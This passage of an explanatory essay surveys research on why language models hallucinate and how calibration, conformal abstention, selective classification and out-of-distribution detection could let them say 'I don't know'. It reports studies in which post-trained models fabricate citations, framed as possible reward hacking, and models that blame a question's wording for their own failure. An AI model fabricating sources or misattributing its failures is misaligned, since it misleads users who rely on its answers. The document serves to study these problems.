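Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the two before it. Their example has two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and two possible endings, "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model can use only the words "out of", so it must treat both prompts alike. If it outputs "her mind" with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q after the "She" prompt and q after the "He" prompt. The average error is one half for every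 q, however much text the model is trained on.

The trigram example doesn't depend on calibration. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that when a prompt has one valid response and C possible responses in all, err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt(G), with no calibration term δ. The model has to answer, so all the probability it doesn't give to the right response goes to wrong ones. If "I don't know" were a valid ending, the trigram model could avoid every error by using it for both prompts, though it would never complete the sentence.

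Letter counting is a more recent case. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. Such models receive the word as tokens, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, in which case V3 lacked a suitable way of working on the problem.

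They suggest that poor representation may also explain invented references, which the singleton bound does not, because a database of titles filled from the same training data would be more reliable than a network. Their example is the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, and two of the models named the wrong university. Poor representation could explain these errors, but they could also have occurred because the correct information appeared only rarely in the training data.

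There is evidence that post-training is another cause. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about case law, medicine and computational science to twelve versions of open-weight models, taken from different stages of training. The questions covered well-known works, obscure but real ones, and some for which no correct citation exists. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking explicitly for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained versions, while the three original base models fabricated less when asked (a fourth, added later, fabricated more). A base model and its post-trained versions share an architecture and pretraining data, so neither missing facts nor poor representations account for the increase. Some of the increase may occur only because post-trained models cite more sources and so have more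 chances to invent one. Naboulsi also acknowledges that instruction-following alone could explain the results.

Some questions have answers that are too hard for any model to compute, whatever its training data. Suppose training dialogues ask for the decryption of a coded message and then give it correctly. A model without the key cannot tell a correct decryption from a random message. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model will then produce wrong decryptions nearly all the time, unless it can break the code or many of the training dialogues give "I don't know" instead of a decryption. This is a very clear case for answering "I don't know."

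### A model without errors

If err is zero, the theorem gives a minimum for δ. With the singleton rate of 0.2 and a hundred million examples, a model that never errs must have a δ of at least 0.18. Kalai and colleagues accept this and write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated".

A nonzero δ can come entirely from honest abstention. Suppose the source always gives the date, and 20% of prompts are about people whose birthdays aren't in the training data. A model that answers the other 80% correctly and says "I don't know" to the rest puts all of its probability on responses above the threshold. The source puts only 80% of its probability on the same responses, because it never says "I don't know", so δ is 0.2. Yet every answer the model gives is correct, and it could state each one with full confidence and have perfect confidence calibration.

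A large δ doesn't show that a model is honest, however. A model that picks a single date for each missing person and gives it every time also puts all of its probability above the threshold. Its δ is also almost exactly 0.2, but it gets nearly all of the missing birthdays wrong. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI found GPT-4 well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This could happen if post-training had taught the model to abstain, but also if it had made the model overconfident.

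A model that can say "I don't know" can respond to new questions without risking a falsehood, because that reply is valid whatever the answer is. This does not contradict *Innovation*, in which a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never generating anything outside its training data. "I don't know", as a reply to a question the data never posed, is outside the training data, but *Innovation* assumes that all unobserved statements are equally likely to be true, and that assumption does not hold for a reply that is always valid.

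### Does the theorem show that hallucination is not inherent?

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is an unintended result of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Vempala, speaking for the group in a December 2025 talk about the work, said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. heise online's *OpenAI Paper* and The Decoder both reported the opposite.

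The theorem does not support heise's reading, because post-training can make a model stop matching the source. It doesn't establish the optimistic conclusion either. Without the calibration condition, the lower bound no longer applies, so the theorem doesn't rule out low error rates, but it also doesn't show how a model could reach them. The separate argument that most benchmarks reward guessing explains why developers might fail to train models to abstain, but it doesn't show whether they would succeed if they tried.

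Allowing "I don't know" removes errors only if a model can recognise the questions it cannot answer. This is trivial in the Arbitrary Facts model, where a learner can keep a list of the questions its data answer. A neural network has no such list, only parameters adjusted to trillions of tokens, and users phrase their questions in ways that the training text never did. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues argue that knowing one's limits can be easy, since a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori. They add that a model that knows some Māori has to determine how confident it is. Large models can answer some questions but not others on most subjects, so they usually have to estimate their confidence too.

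Abstention also doesn't prevent errors that a model makes when it has the facts it needs. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) agrees with Kalai and colleagues that abstaining when uncertain would help, but objects that even a model with perfect search results may misread them or fail to resolve a conflict between them and what it learned in training. The question about the Ds in DEEPSEEK is an example. The prompt contained both the word and an instruction to give a number only if the model knew it.

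## Does good calibration tell a model which questions it can answer?

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It has learned the answers to 50 and guesses on the other 50, but reports 75% confidence every time. It gets the first 50 right and about half of the guesses, so about 75 of its answers are correct. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for guesses as for answers it has learned. A developer who sets a confidence threshold for abstention can therefore only make it answer every question or none.

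If the model instead reports 100% confidence on the questions it can answer and 50% on the rest, it is still perfectly calibrated. But a threshold of 60% now removes all 25 errors, along with 25 correct guesses.

The second set of scores has better discrimination. Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores carry no information, and 1 means they separate right from wrong perfectly. Reporting 75% every time gives 0.5. Reporting 100% or 50% gives only 0.83, because a third of the right answers are lucky guesses with the same score as the wrong ones. The same scores get an AUROC of 1 for separating questions the model knows from questions it doesn't,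 so an AUROC figure means little unless the report says what is being ranked.

Good discrimination doesn't require calibration either. Scores of 51% and 50% would give the same AUROC of 0.83, even though every answer scored 51% would be right. A developer could fix this by testing the model on held-out questions and relabelling 51% as 100%, but relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model reports 75% for all of them.

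That model's calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If users ask only questions on which it guesses, it will be right half the time but still report 75% confidence. The model that reports 100% or 50% stays calibrated for any mix.

Calibration allows such different behaviour because it only concerns averages over the inputs that a model treats alike, however coarse those groups are. As Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo note in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), even a language model that ignores the context and always predicts each token with its overall frequency is fully calibrated. Such a model is of little use, like the forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning.

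### Randomness and ignorance

A forecast of 50% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. A fair coin lands heads half the time, and no further knowledge would improve the forecast. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, someone who hasn't seen it should also give heads a 50% chance, but one look would show them how it will land. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric (it comes from randomness) and the second epistemic (it comes from ignorance).

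Language models face both kinds of uncertainty. If people asked to name any date choose each of the 365 equally often, a good model gives each date a probability of 1/365, and any date it outputs is valid. It also gives each date 1/365 when asked for a birthday missing from its training data, but then its answer is almost certainly false. The many ways to word a reply add more randomness. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) use the prompt "Tell me about digit 5641 of π". The reply "That is 7" may have a low probability because the model has not learned the digit, or just because there are many other true replies.

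For a calibrated model, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues write the average uncertainty of its predictions as a sum:

H(q) = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | q)

H(q) is the average entropy of the model's predictions, H(Y | X) is the randomness that remains even with perfect use of the context X, and I(Y; X | q) is the information about the next token Y that is in the context but that the model fails to use. H(q) is one bit for both coins. All of it is randomness for the fair coin and ignorance for the coin with identical faces, but the model's prediction shows only the total.

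More training data of the usual kind doesn't help. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) explains why, using the example of a model that predicts from X-rays whether a bone needs a cast. The model predicts a 50% chance that a cast is needed for each scan in a large group it cannot tell apart. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not. If each scan has one doctor's label, the labels split evenly in both cases, however many scans there are.

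A second doctor's independent label separates the two cases, because the doctors disagree half the time on ambiguous scans and never on clear ones. Likewise, the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the coin with identical faces.

A model's ignorance is easier to detect when a question has exactly one right answer. Any uncertainty about the answer's meaning is then ignorance, so if the model's sampled answers differ in meaning, it may not know the answer. This test works for questions about birthdays but not for requests with many valid responses, so using it requires knowing which type of question was asked.

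### Predicting pairs

Johnson and colleagues turned the idea of a second answer into a training method. They train a model on questions that each come with two independent answers from the source. The model learns to predict the first answer, then the second given the first. They compare this to letting a student peek at someone else's paper. An expert gains nothing by peeking, so how much the first answer changes the model's prediction of the second measures what the model was missing.

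Once trained, the model needs only one answer at a time. It generates an answer y, treats y as if an expert had given it, and computes the probability of y appearing again. The confidence score is the ratio of the two probabilities:

C(y | x) = p̂(y | x) / p̂(y again | y, x)

| Case | Probability of the answer | Probability after seeing it once | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair coin, "heads" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
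| Coin with identical faces, "heads" | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any date will do | 1/365 | 1/365 | 1 |
| Birthday missing from the data | 1/365 | 1 | 1/365 |

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model is calibrated at predicting pairs, the probability that the source would never give the answer is at most 1 − C. To see why, let p be the source's true probability of answer y, which varies across the questions the model treats alike. Calibration on pairs makes p̂(y | x) equal to the average of p, and the model's predicted probability of getting y twice equal to the average of p². So C is the square of the average of p, divided by the average of p². By Cauchy–Schwarz, C is at most the share of these questions for which p is above zero. So if a system responds only when 1 − C is at most 5%, and chooses its responses using only the model's predictions, at most 5% of its responses will be answers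 the source would never give.

Johnson and colleagues tested this on a small, 19-million-parameter language model trained from scratch on true statements about the digits of π. Early digits appeared more often than later ones, and the model had not learned digit 2506. For that digit, C was 0.094 for a statement that it is spelled S-E-V-E-N and 0.53 for "That's an even number". These values are sensible because about one digit in ten is a seven and half are even. Across the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was generally slightly below 1 − C, as the theorem predicts. Filtering by C worked as well as or better than filtering by the probability of the text or by agreement among samples. But C sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and reached 10,000 or more for some malformed sentences. They attribute this to the difficulty of being calibrated over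 all possible pairs of texts.

A common alternative is to train several models and treat their disagreement as a measure of ignorance. This misses any error that the models share. Johnson and colleagues compared such an ensemble with pair-trained networks on photographs that had each been labelled by more than 50 people. The networks had to predict how the labels would split. When the researchers made the task harder by scrambling the centre of each image and adding classes, the squared error of an ensemble of eight networks rose from 0.053 to 0.148, but its estimate of that error stayed at 0.014. For the better of two pair-trained networks, the error rose from 0.052 to 0.150, and its estimate rose from 0.054 to 0.153.

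Disagreement within an ensemble of language models also misses the errors the models share, though this may matter less for large models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models of similar size from several open-weight families and found that disagreement shrank more slowly than shared error as the models grew, so disagreement captured a growing part of the total. Their figures depend on an estimate of how random text is, which no one can observe directly.

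The main obstacle to pair prediction is getting the data, because the method needs two independent answers to the same question. Two news articles based on the same press release, for example, are not independent. Their shared wording would make an answer look more repeatable than it is, which lowers C and causes needless abstention. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs for fine-tuning instead of pretraining. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the theory to more than two answers per question, which reveals more about how the true probabilities vary, but their experiments are on images. Even perfect pairs would not expose a misconception that the experts share, because the source does give that answer.

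Reporting a second number also creates a second way to be miscalibrated. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) points out that predictions with the same mean but different stated uncertainty can be calibrated as a group but miscalibrated at each level of uncertainty. For example, a model might call half of its 50% forecasts firm and half tentative. If the event happens after 60% of the firm forecasts and 40% of the tentative ones, the 50% forecasts are calibrated overall but not within either half.

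### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer with an imperfect confidence score can still control the average error rate by using held-out data to choose the threshold below which the system abstains. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) does this with conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turn any score into a guarantee. The paper scores each response by the number of other responses sampled from the same model that agree with it.

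To set the threshold, the developer runs the model on n held-out questions with known answers. For a target error rate α, the rule is to take the lowest threshold at which

(number of wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 held-out questions and a target of 5%, this allows four wrong answers. If the model also got the next question wrong, there would be five wrong answers among 100 questions. As long as each of the 100 questions was equally likely to come last, the chance that the last one is among those five is at most 5%. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how good the score is.

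A poor score instead makes the model abstain more often. The model that reports 75% every time would get about 25 of the 99 questions wrong, so the rule would make it abstain on everything. The model that reports 100% or 50% could keep answering the half it knows. In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues kept the error rate within the target on two sets of questions. On the set with long answers, using the agreement score led to far fewer abstentions than using the probability of the text. They note that no such score can detect cases where the model is completely sure of a wrong answer.

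The 5% is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. A system that answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong also meets the target. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, therefore bound the share of correct answers among the answers given. The developer chooses the answer rate, and for a large held-out set the bound is roughly

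share correct among answers ≥ (share of right answers kept × accuracy without abstention) / answer rate

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right when it always answers. If a threshold halves the answer rate but keeps three quarters of the right answers, 90% of the remaining answers are correct. If the threshold couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, it would keep only half of the right answers, and accuracy would stay at 60%. Using a score based on the model's internal activations, Xu and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 75% on the remaining answers across six datasets, the best result among the methods they compared.

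### Averages and individual questions

Suppose 90% of questions are about famous people and 10% are about obscure people. A system makes no errors on the first group but gets half of the second wrong. Its overall error rate is the promised 5%, but someone who asks only about obscure people gets a wrong answer half the time.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem for a doctor predicting how far a drug will lower patients' blood pressure. Ranges that are right for 95% of patients overall could be wrong for every patient under 25. Patients would prefer a 95% guarantee for people exactly like them. Earlier work had proved that, without assumptions about the data, a method can offer this guarantee for continuous measurements only if its ranges are infinitely long on average. If no earlier patient had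 exactly the same measurements, the data cannot rule out that such patients respond differently.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could give a weaker guarantee, such as 95% accuracy within every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. One crude method is to require 99.5% accuracy overall. Errors then affect at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if they all fall in one such group, they affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this kind of solution. It usually makes the ranges very wide.

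Their theorems are about numerical ranges, but the same difficulty applies to abstention. A system that always abstains is the counterpart of an infinite range. When many people ask a question in the same words, it is possible to keep a record of right and wrong answers to it. A new question has no such record, so any guarantee for it has to come from other questions that someone has judged similar.

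Guarantees are possible for a limited set of groups chosen in advance. For example, a developer with enough held-out questions on each of medicine, law and sport could set a separate threshold for each subject. The most important group for hallucination is questions the model's training data don't cover, but a developer can set a separate threshold for them only if the system can recognise them.

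Conformal guarantees also fail when the mix of questions changes, because both methods described above assume that new questions are interchangeable with the held-out ones. If the share of questions about obscure people rises from 10% to 40%, the error rate in the example rises from 5% to 20%, even though the model and the threshold stay the same. A developer who calibrates a chatbot on trivia has no guarantee once users start asking about case law.

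### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

A model that abstains should ideally identify the reason. If the question is unclear, it should ask the user to clarify, and if the model lacks the fact, it should search for it or admit that it can't answer. In April 2026, *Beyond "I Don't Know"* tested this with more than 3,500 questions and 18 models, mostly from 2025. The models had no search tools. They could answer, output "Data Uncertain" if the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or output "Model Uncertain" if it was clear but they couldn't answer it. For an answerable question, "Model Uncertain" was the correct label only if that particular model had failed to answer correctly.

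The test gives each label an F1 score from 0 to 100, which combines how many of the relevant cases a model found with how often its label was right. Some of the results were:

| Model | Factual questions: flaw in the question | Factual questions: model's own gap | Mathematics: flaw in the question | Mathematics: model's own gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
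| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

These scores overstate the models' ability because the test's formula also gives points for guessing. A system that labelled every question "Data Uncertain" would score 67 for detecting flawed questions and 0 for recognising its own gaps. Choosing between the labels by tossing a coin would score 50 on both. On factual questions, eight of the 18 models averaged less than 50 across the two labels. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged just over 70, so they had some ability to tell the cases apart.

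Models do sometimes confuse the two reasons, although a low score for recognising gaps doesn't always mean they did, because a confident wrong answer also counts as a missed gap. One question asked which joke an editor had removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, yet models that lacked it often called the question vague or unverifiable. Models made the opposite mistake on a problem about two chocolate makers that left out a necessary quantity. They introduced symbols for the unknown amounts, then attributed the failure to their own inability to work them out.

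Models that solved more problems were not reliably better at recognising their own failures. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B solved 80.0% of the mathematics problems, against 78.9% for the ordinary version, but it scored zero for recognising its own failures, while the ordinary version scored 84.8. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* suggests that training for strong reasoning may lead models to expect that a solution always exists, so that when they don't find one, they attribute the failure to the question.

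Training aimed at the distinction helped two small models. The researchers made some mathematics problems far too hard and others incomplete, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and correct labels, and to penalise wrong answers more than admissions of failure. Qwen3-4B's score for recognising its own gaps in mathematics rose from 23.3 to 53.5 with no loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on solvable problems lowered it to 13.3. Its score on factual questions, which were not part of the training, also rose, but only from 7.6 to 20.7.

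## Can a learner recognise a question that its training data do not cover?

Suppose a fairground ride has an unwritten minimum height, and a learner has records of which children the attendant let on. The tallest child refused was 118 cm and the shortest admitted was 121 cm. The learner can be sure that the attendant will refuse a child of 110 cm and admit one of 130 cm, even if the records contain no child of either height. It should abstain for a child of 120 cm, because both answers are consistent with the records. In this sense, data cover a question if they are consistent with only one answer.

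The gap shrinks quickly as records accumulate, as the reasoning behind the Good–Turing estimate shows. After n records, a new child falls in the gap only if they are the tallest refused or the shortest admitted of all n + 1 children. If the children arrive in random order, the chance of this is at most 2/(n + 1). The learner therefore abstains for about 2% of new children with 99 records and about 0.2% with 999, and it never makes a mistake.

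### Answering only when every rule agrees

Learning theorists call each candidate rule a hypothesis, and a learner's hypothesis class is the set of rules it considers. The learner at the fairground keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, answers when they all agree, and abstains otherwise. If the true rule is in the class, the learner always keeps it, so an answer shared by all the remaining hypotheses can't be wrong.

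Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, set two standards for learners that can answer "I don't know". A learner is reliable if every "yes" and "no" it outputs is correct. A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this standard, so they also require the learner to be useful: with high probability, the program it produces must abstain on only a small fraction of cases. Their example is the US tax rule for who counts as a dependent. A teacher first gives examples of simple parts of the rule, such as "under 19 or in college", and then of larger parts built from those. At each step there are few enough candidate rules for the learner to list them all. The finished program classifies nearly everyone, but it can abstain on a taxpayer's great-great-great-granddaughter if the ancestors linking them are all dead. Rivest and Sloan think it unlikely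 that any efficient algorithm could learn arbitrary rules without such a teacher.

Their learner sees random examples, whereas in *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) an adversary chooses every question. Whenever the learner abstains, it is told the right answer. With high probability it must never answer wrongly, and the number of abstentions must stay below a fixed limit. If the class contains |H| hypotheses and the answers are free of noise, the agreement strategy abstains at most |H| − 1 times, because the answer revealed after each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis.

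One of their examples shows that ordinary training does not record which predictions the data determine. The cost of a road is an unknown weighted sum of three features. A route planner's data include a road with features (1, 1, 1) that costs 3 and a road with features (1, 0, 0) that costs 1. By subtraction, a road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, although the data include no such road. The cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1) could be anything. A standard regression might settle on the weights (1, 1, 1), which fit both observations, and predict a cost of 1 for that road, when the true cost is 0. It would predict 2 for the (0, 1, 1) road in the same way. The fitted weights do not show that the data determine only the second of these costs, because the regression has kept a single hypothesis and discarded the rest. Training a neural network also produces a single hypothesis.

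A learner that never guesses may have to abstain far more often than a guessing learner would make mistakes. Suppose an item qualifies if it has every feature on some unknown list, chosen from 40 possible features. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes before it has the rule. Li and colleagues note that a learner that must not make mistakes may need to abstain on the order of 2²⁰ times, or about a million. In the fairground example, an adversary could send an endless series of children whose heights fall in the remaining gap, so no fixed limit on abstentions would hold.

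### The price of a richer class

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, proved that no strategy that is certain to avoid errors can answer more questions than the agreement strategy. If a learner answers where two surviving hypotheses disagree, the one it contradicts might be the truth. For a finite class and n random examples, they also proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

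answer rate ≥ 1 − (|H| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

If there are fewer possible questions than hypotheses, the number of questions replaces |H|. The matching bound for a learner that always answers uses the logarithm of |H| rather than |H|. With 1,000 hypotheses and 100,000 examples, that learner errs on at most about 0.01% of questions at 95% confidence, while the error-free learner may have to abstain on up to 0.7%. With a million hypotheses, the error bound is still under 0.02%, but the bound on the answer rate no longer guarantees that the error-free learner answers any questions.

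A raffle example shows that this difference is not just an artefact of the proof. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 tickets wins, and the examples so far are all losing tickets. Any unseen ticket could be the winner, so a learner that must never err has to abstain on all of them. A learner that always answers "loses" is wrong about only one ticket.

Birthdays are a more extreme case, because every assignment of dates to people is a possible hypothesis. The hypotheses consistent with the data agree on a person's birthday only if the data contain it. The agreement strategy is then equivalent to the earlier program that memorises its training set, and its abstention rate is the missing mass.

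With infinitely many hypotheses, the error-free learner may have to abstain on everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the hypotheses are straight lines. The "yes" cases lie on one arc and the "no" cases on another, with the arcs bulging towards each other like the marks )(. For any unseen point, some line separates it from the examples on its own arc and still classifies every example correctly. The learner must therefore abstain on every unseen point, so its answer rate is zero for any finite sample. Yet the problem is easy for a learner that may err. By a standard bound that El-Yaniv and Wiener quote, any line that fits 10,000 examples is wrong on at most 0.7% of new points, with 95% confidence. The zero answer rate depends on where the points lie, though, and they prove that lines allow a useful answer rate when the points come from a mixture of bell curves.

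A large neural network with parameters to spare can usually fit the training data equally well with other settings that give a different answer to a new question. A strict agreement strategy would then abstain even on reworded versions of questions in the training set. Practical methods therefore have to accept some errors, as the conformal thresholds described earlier do. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extended the theory to noisy data. They showed that, under certain conditions, a learner can match the best hypothesis in its class by abstaining in a region that shrinks as the data grow. Finding that region exactly is computationally hard, so they approximated it.

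Researchers are still looking for ways to apply this idea to networks with billions of weights. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a preprint from October 2026 by Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling. Their method estimates how uncertainty in a trained network's weights affects some of its predictions, without first working out which weights matter most. Highfield adds that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

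### Questions from a different source

The agreement strategy makes no errors even if new questions come from a different source than the training data, provided that the true rule stays the same. However, the learner may answer fewer of them. For example, if every new child is between 118 and 121 cm tall, the learner always abstains.

Systems that don't keep track of the surviving hypotheses need another way to tell when to abstain. One option is out-of-distribution detection, which means looking for inputs unlike the training data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a detector can learn to do this from familiar inputs alone. They call detection learnable if there is a single algorithm whose error rate gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible as its sample grows, for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

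Detecting unfamiliar inputs is generally not learnable if their distribution may overlap with that of familiar inputs. A detector should accept an input that could come from either distribution when unfamiliar inputs are rare, and reject it when they are common. But the training data contain only familiar inputs and are the same in both cases, so the detector has to make the same choice in both.

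Detection can still fail when the distributions don't overlap, because unfamiliar inputs could lie in the gaps between training examples. For fully connected networks, a basic type of neural network, Fang and colleagues prove that a large enough network can learn to detect every non-overlapping distribution if the number of possible inputs is finite, but that no network can if it is infinite. The number of possible texts of limited length is finite, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token questions, too many for any detector to see in training. In an extended version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, so the problem is not just where to put the threshold.

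More specific assumptions make detection possible. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the case where unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance from familiar ones. The detector can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject all others. This is a version of the agreement strategy, because the detector accepts an input only if no scenario compatible with the data would make it unfamiliar. Garov and Chaudhuri also give a detector for the case where the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and at least one has a density that changes smoothly. They think real data may have such properties, which would explain why detectors often work reasonably well despite the negative theorems. But they prove that detection fails if all one knows is that the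 distributions don't overlap, whatever decision rule the detector uses and however many examples it draws.

A question's similarity to those in the training data is a poor guide to whether the data contain its answer. "When was Ann Lee born?" and "When was Ann Leigh born?" are nearly identical, yet the data may contain the answer to only one of them. Both questions may also come from the same source, with only chance determining which answer is in the sample. The covered and uncovered questions then have the same distribution. A detector that has learned only what birthday questions generally look like would accept both. To tell them apart, it has to retain information about the particular examples in its training set.

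### Using the new questions

A developer may have access to the new questions without knowing their answers. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) showed how such questions can help. It gives the example of a classifier of lung scans trained before 2019, which may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19. A single COVID scan may look unremarkable, but a cluster of similar new scans is suspicious.

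Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches the hypothesis class for a rule that agrees with this classifier on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new questions. It abstains on the questions where the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such rule. At the fairground, if half of today's queue is 120 cm tall, cutoffs of 119 cm and 121 cm would treat half of the queue differently, so the algorithm abstains on those children. If only one child in a long queue is 120 cm tall, it answers and risks a single error.

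The guarantee depends on the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that the hypothesis class can label in every possible way. For lines in a plane, d is 3. With n labelled training examples and n new questions, and leaving out logarithmic factors, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

abstention rate on questions like the training data + error rate on new questions ≤ √(d/n)

For large n, this gives a high answer rate even on the two arcs, because the algorithm is allowed to make a few errors. The bound doesn't limit abstention on questions from a different source. If those questions have nothing in common with the training data, the algorithm may have to abstain on all of them.

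In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and then added capitals to the test data. A variant of the algorithm that uses no labels rejected mostly capitals and was highly accurate on the letters it kept.

Companies that run chatbots have plenty of unanswered questions in their logs, but the guarantee would not help them much with arbitrary facts. If nothing links one person's birthday to another's, d is at least the number of people, so n must be far larger than that number. Computation is another obstacle. *Beyond Perturbations* assumes a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule in the class, and *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) gives evidence that this learning is harder than ordinary learning, even for simple rules that only check whether every feature on a list is present.

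### Confidence far from the data

Developers often use a network's confidence to decide when it should abstain. This works only if confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for a common type of image classifier, confidence instead rises on inputs far from the training data.

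A ReLU is a simple unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region its outputs are linear functions of the input. Imagine moving away from the origin in a straight line. Because the number of regions is finite, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the score of each class k changes at a constant rate:

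f_k(αx) = α · (v_k · x) + a_k

Here x is the direction, α is the distance travelled, and v_k and a_k are constants for that region. If the classes have different slopes v_k · x, the gap between the top score and the others grows linearly with α. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that depend on these gaps, so confidence approaches 100% as α increases. For two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

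The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have the same slope vector v_k in any region. Identical slope vectors would be very unusual in a trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, doesn't help because the gaps between them still grow without limit.

Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function (RBF) network trained on the same data does not give high confidence far from the data. An RBF network scores an input by its distance to each stored training example, and each example's influence fades with distance. Far from all of them, every score approaches zero, so the network gives each class about the same probability. High confidence far from the data is therefore not a consequence of learning from a finite sample.

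Their remedy for ReLU networks was to change the training objective. Half of the inputs in each training batch were noise images, made by shuffling the pixels of real images or choosing pixel values at random, then blurring the result. The network was trained to give every class equal probability on these images, even after an algorithm had altered them slightly to maximise its confidence. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated sets of real images, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

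The theorem does not apply to chatbots. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that even images fail this condition because pixel values have a fixed range. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so it can't be scaled up in the way the theorem requires. But the usual training loss for both classifiers and language models is computed only on training examples, and it doesn't directly penalise high confidence anywhere else. A language model's confidence on an unfamiliar question therefore depends on how it generalises from those examples.

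### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

Another idea is to train a model of the inputs themselves and abstain when it gives a new input a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. They trained a generative image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits, and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the house numbers averaged about 3,300 fewer bits per image, although the training data contained nothing like them.

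The same happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. One, PixelCNN, predicts each value in an image from the values before it, much as a language model predicts tokens. But a model trained on house numbers did not give pictures of animals and vehicles a higher likelihood than house numbers. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images.

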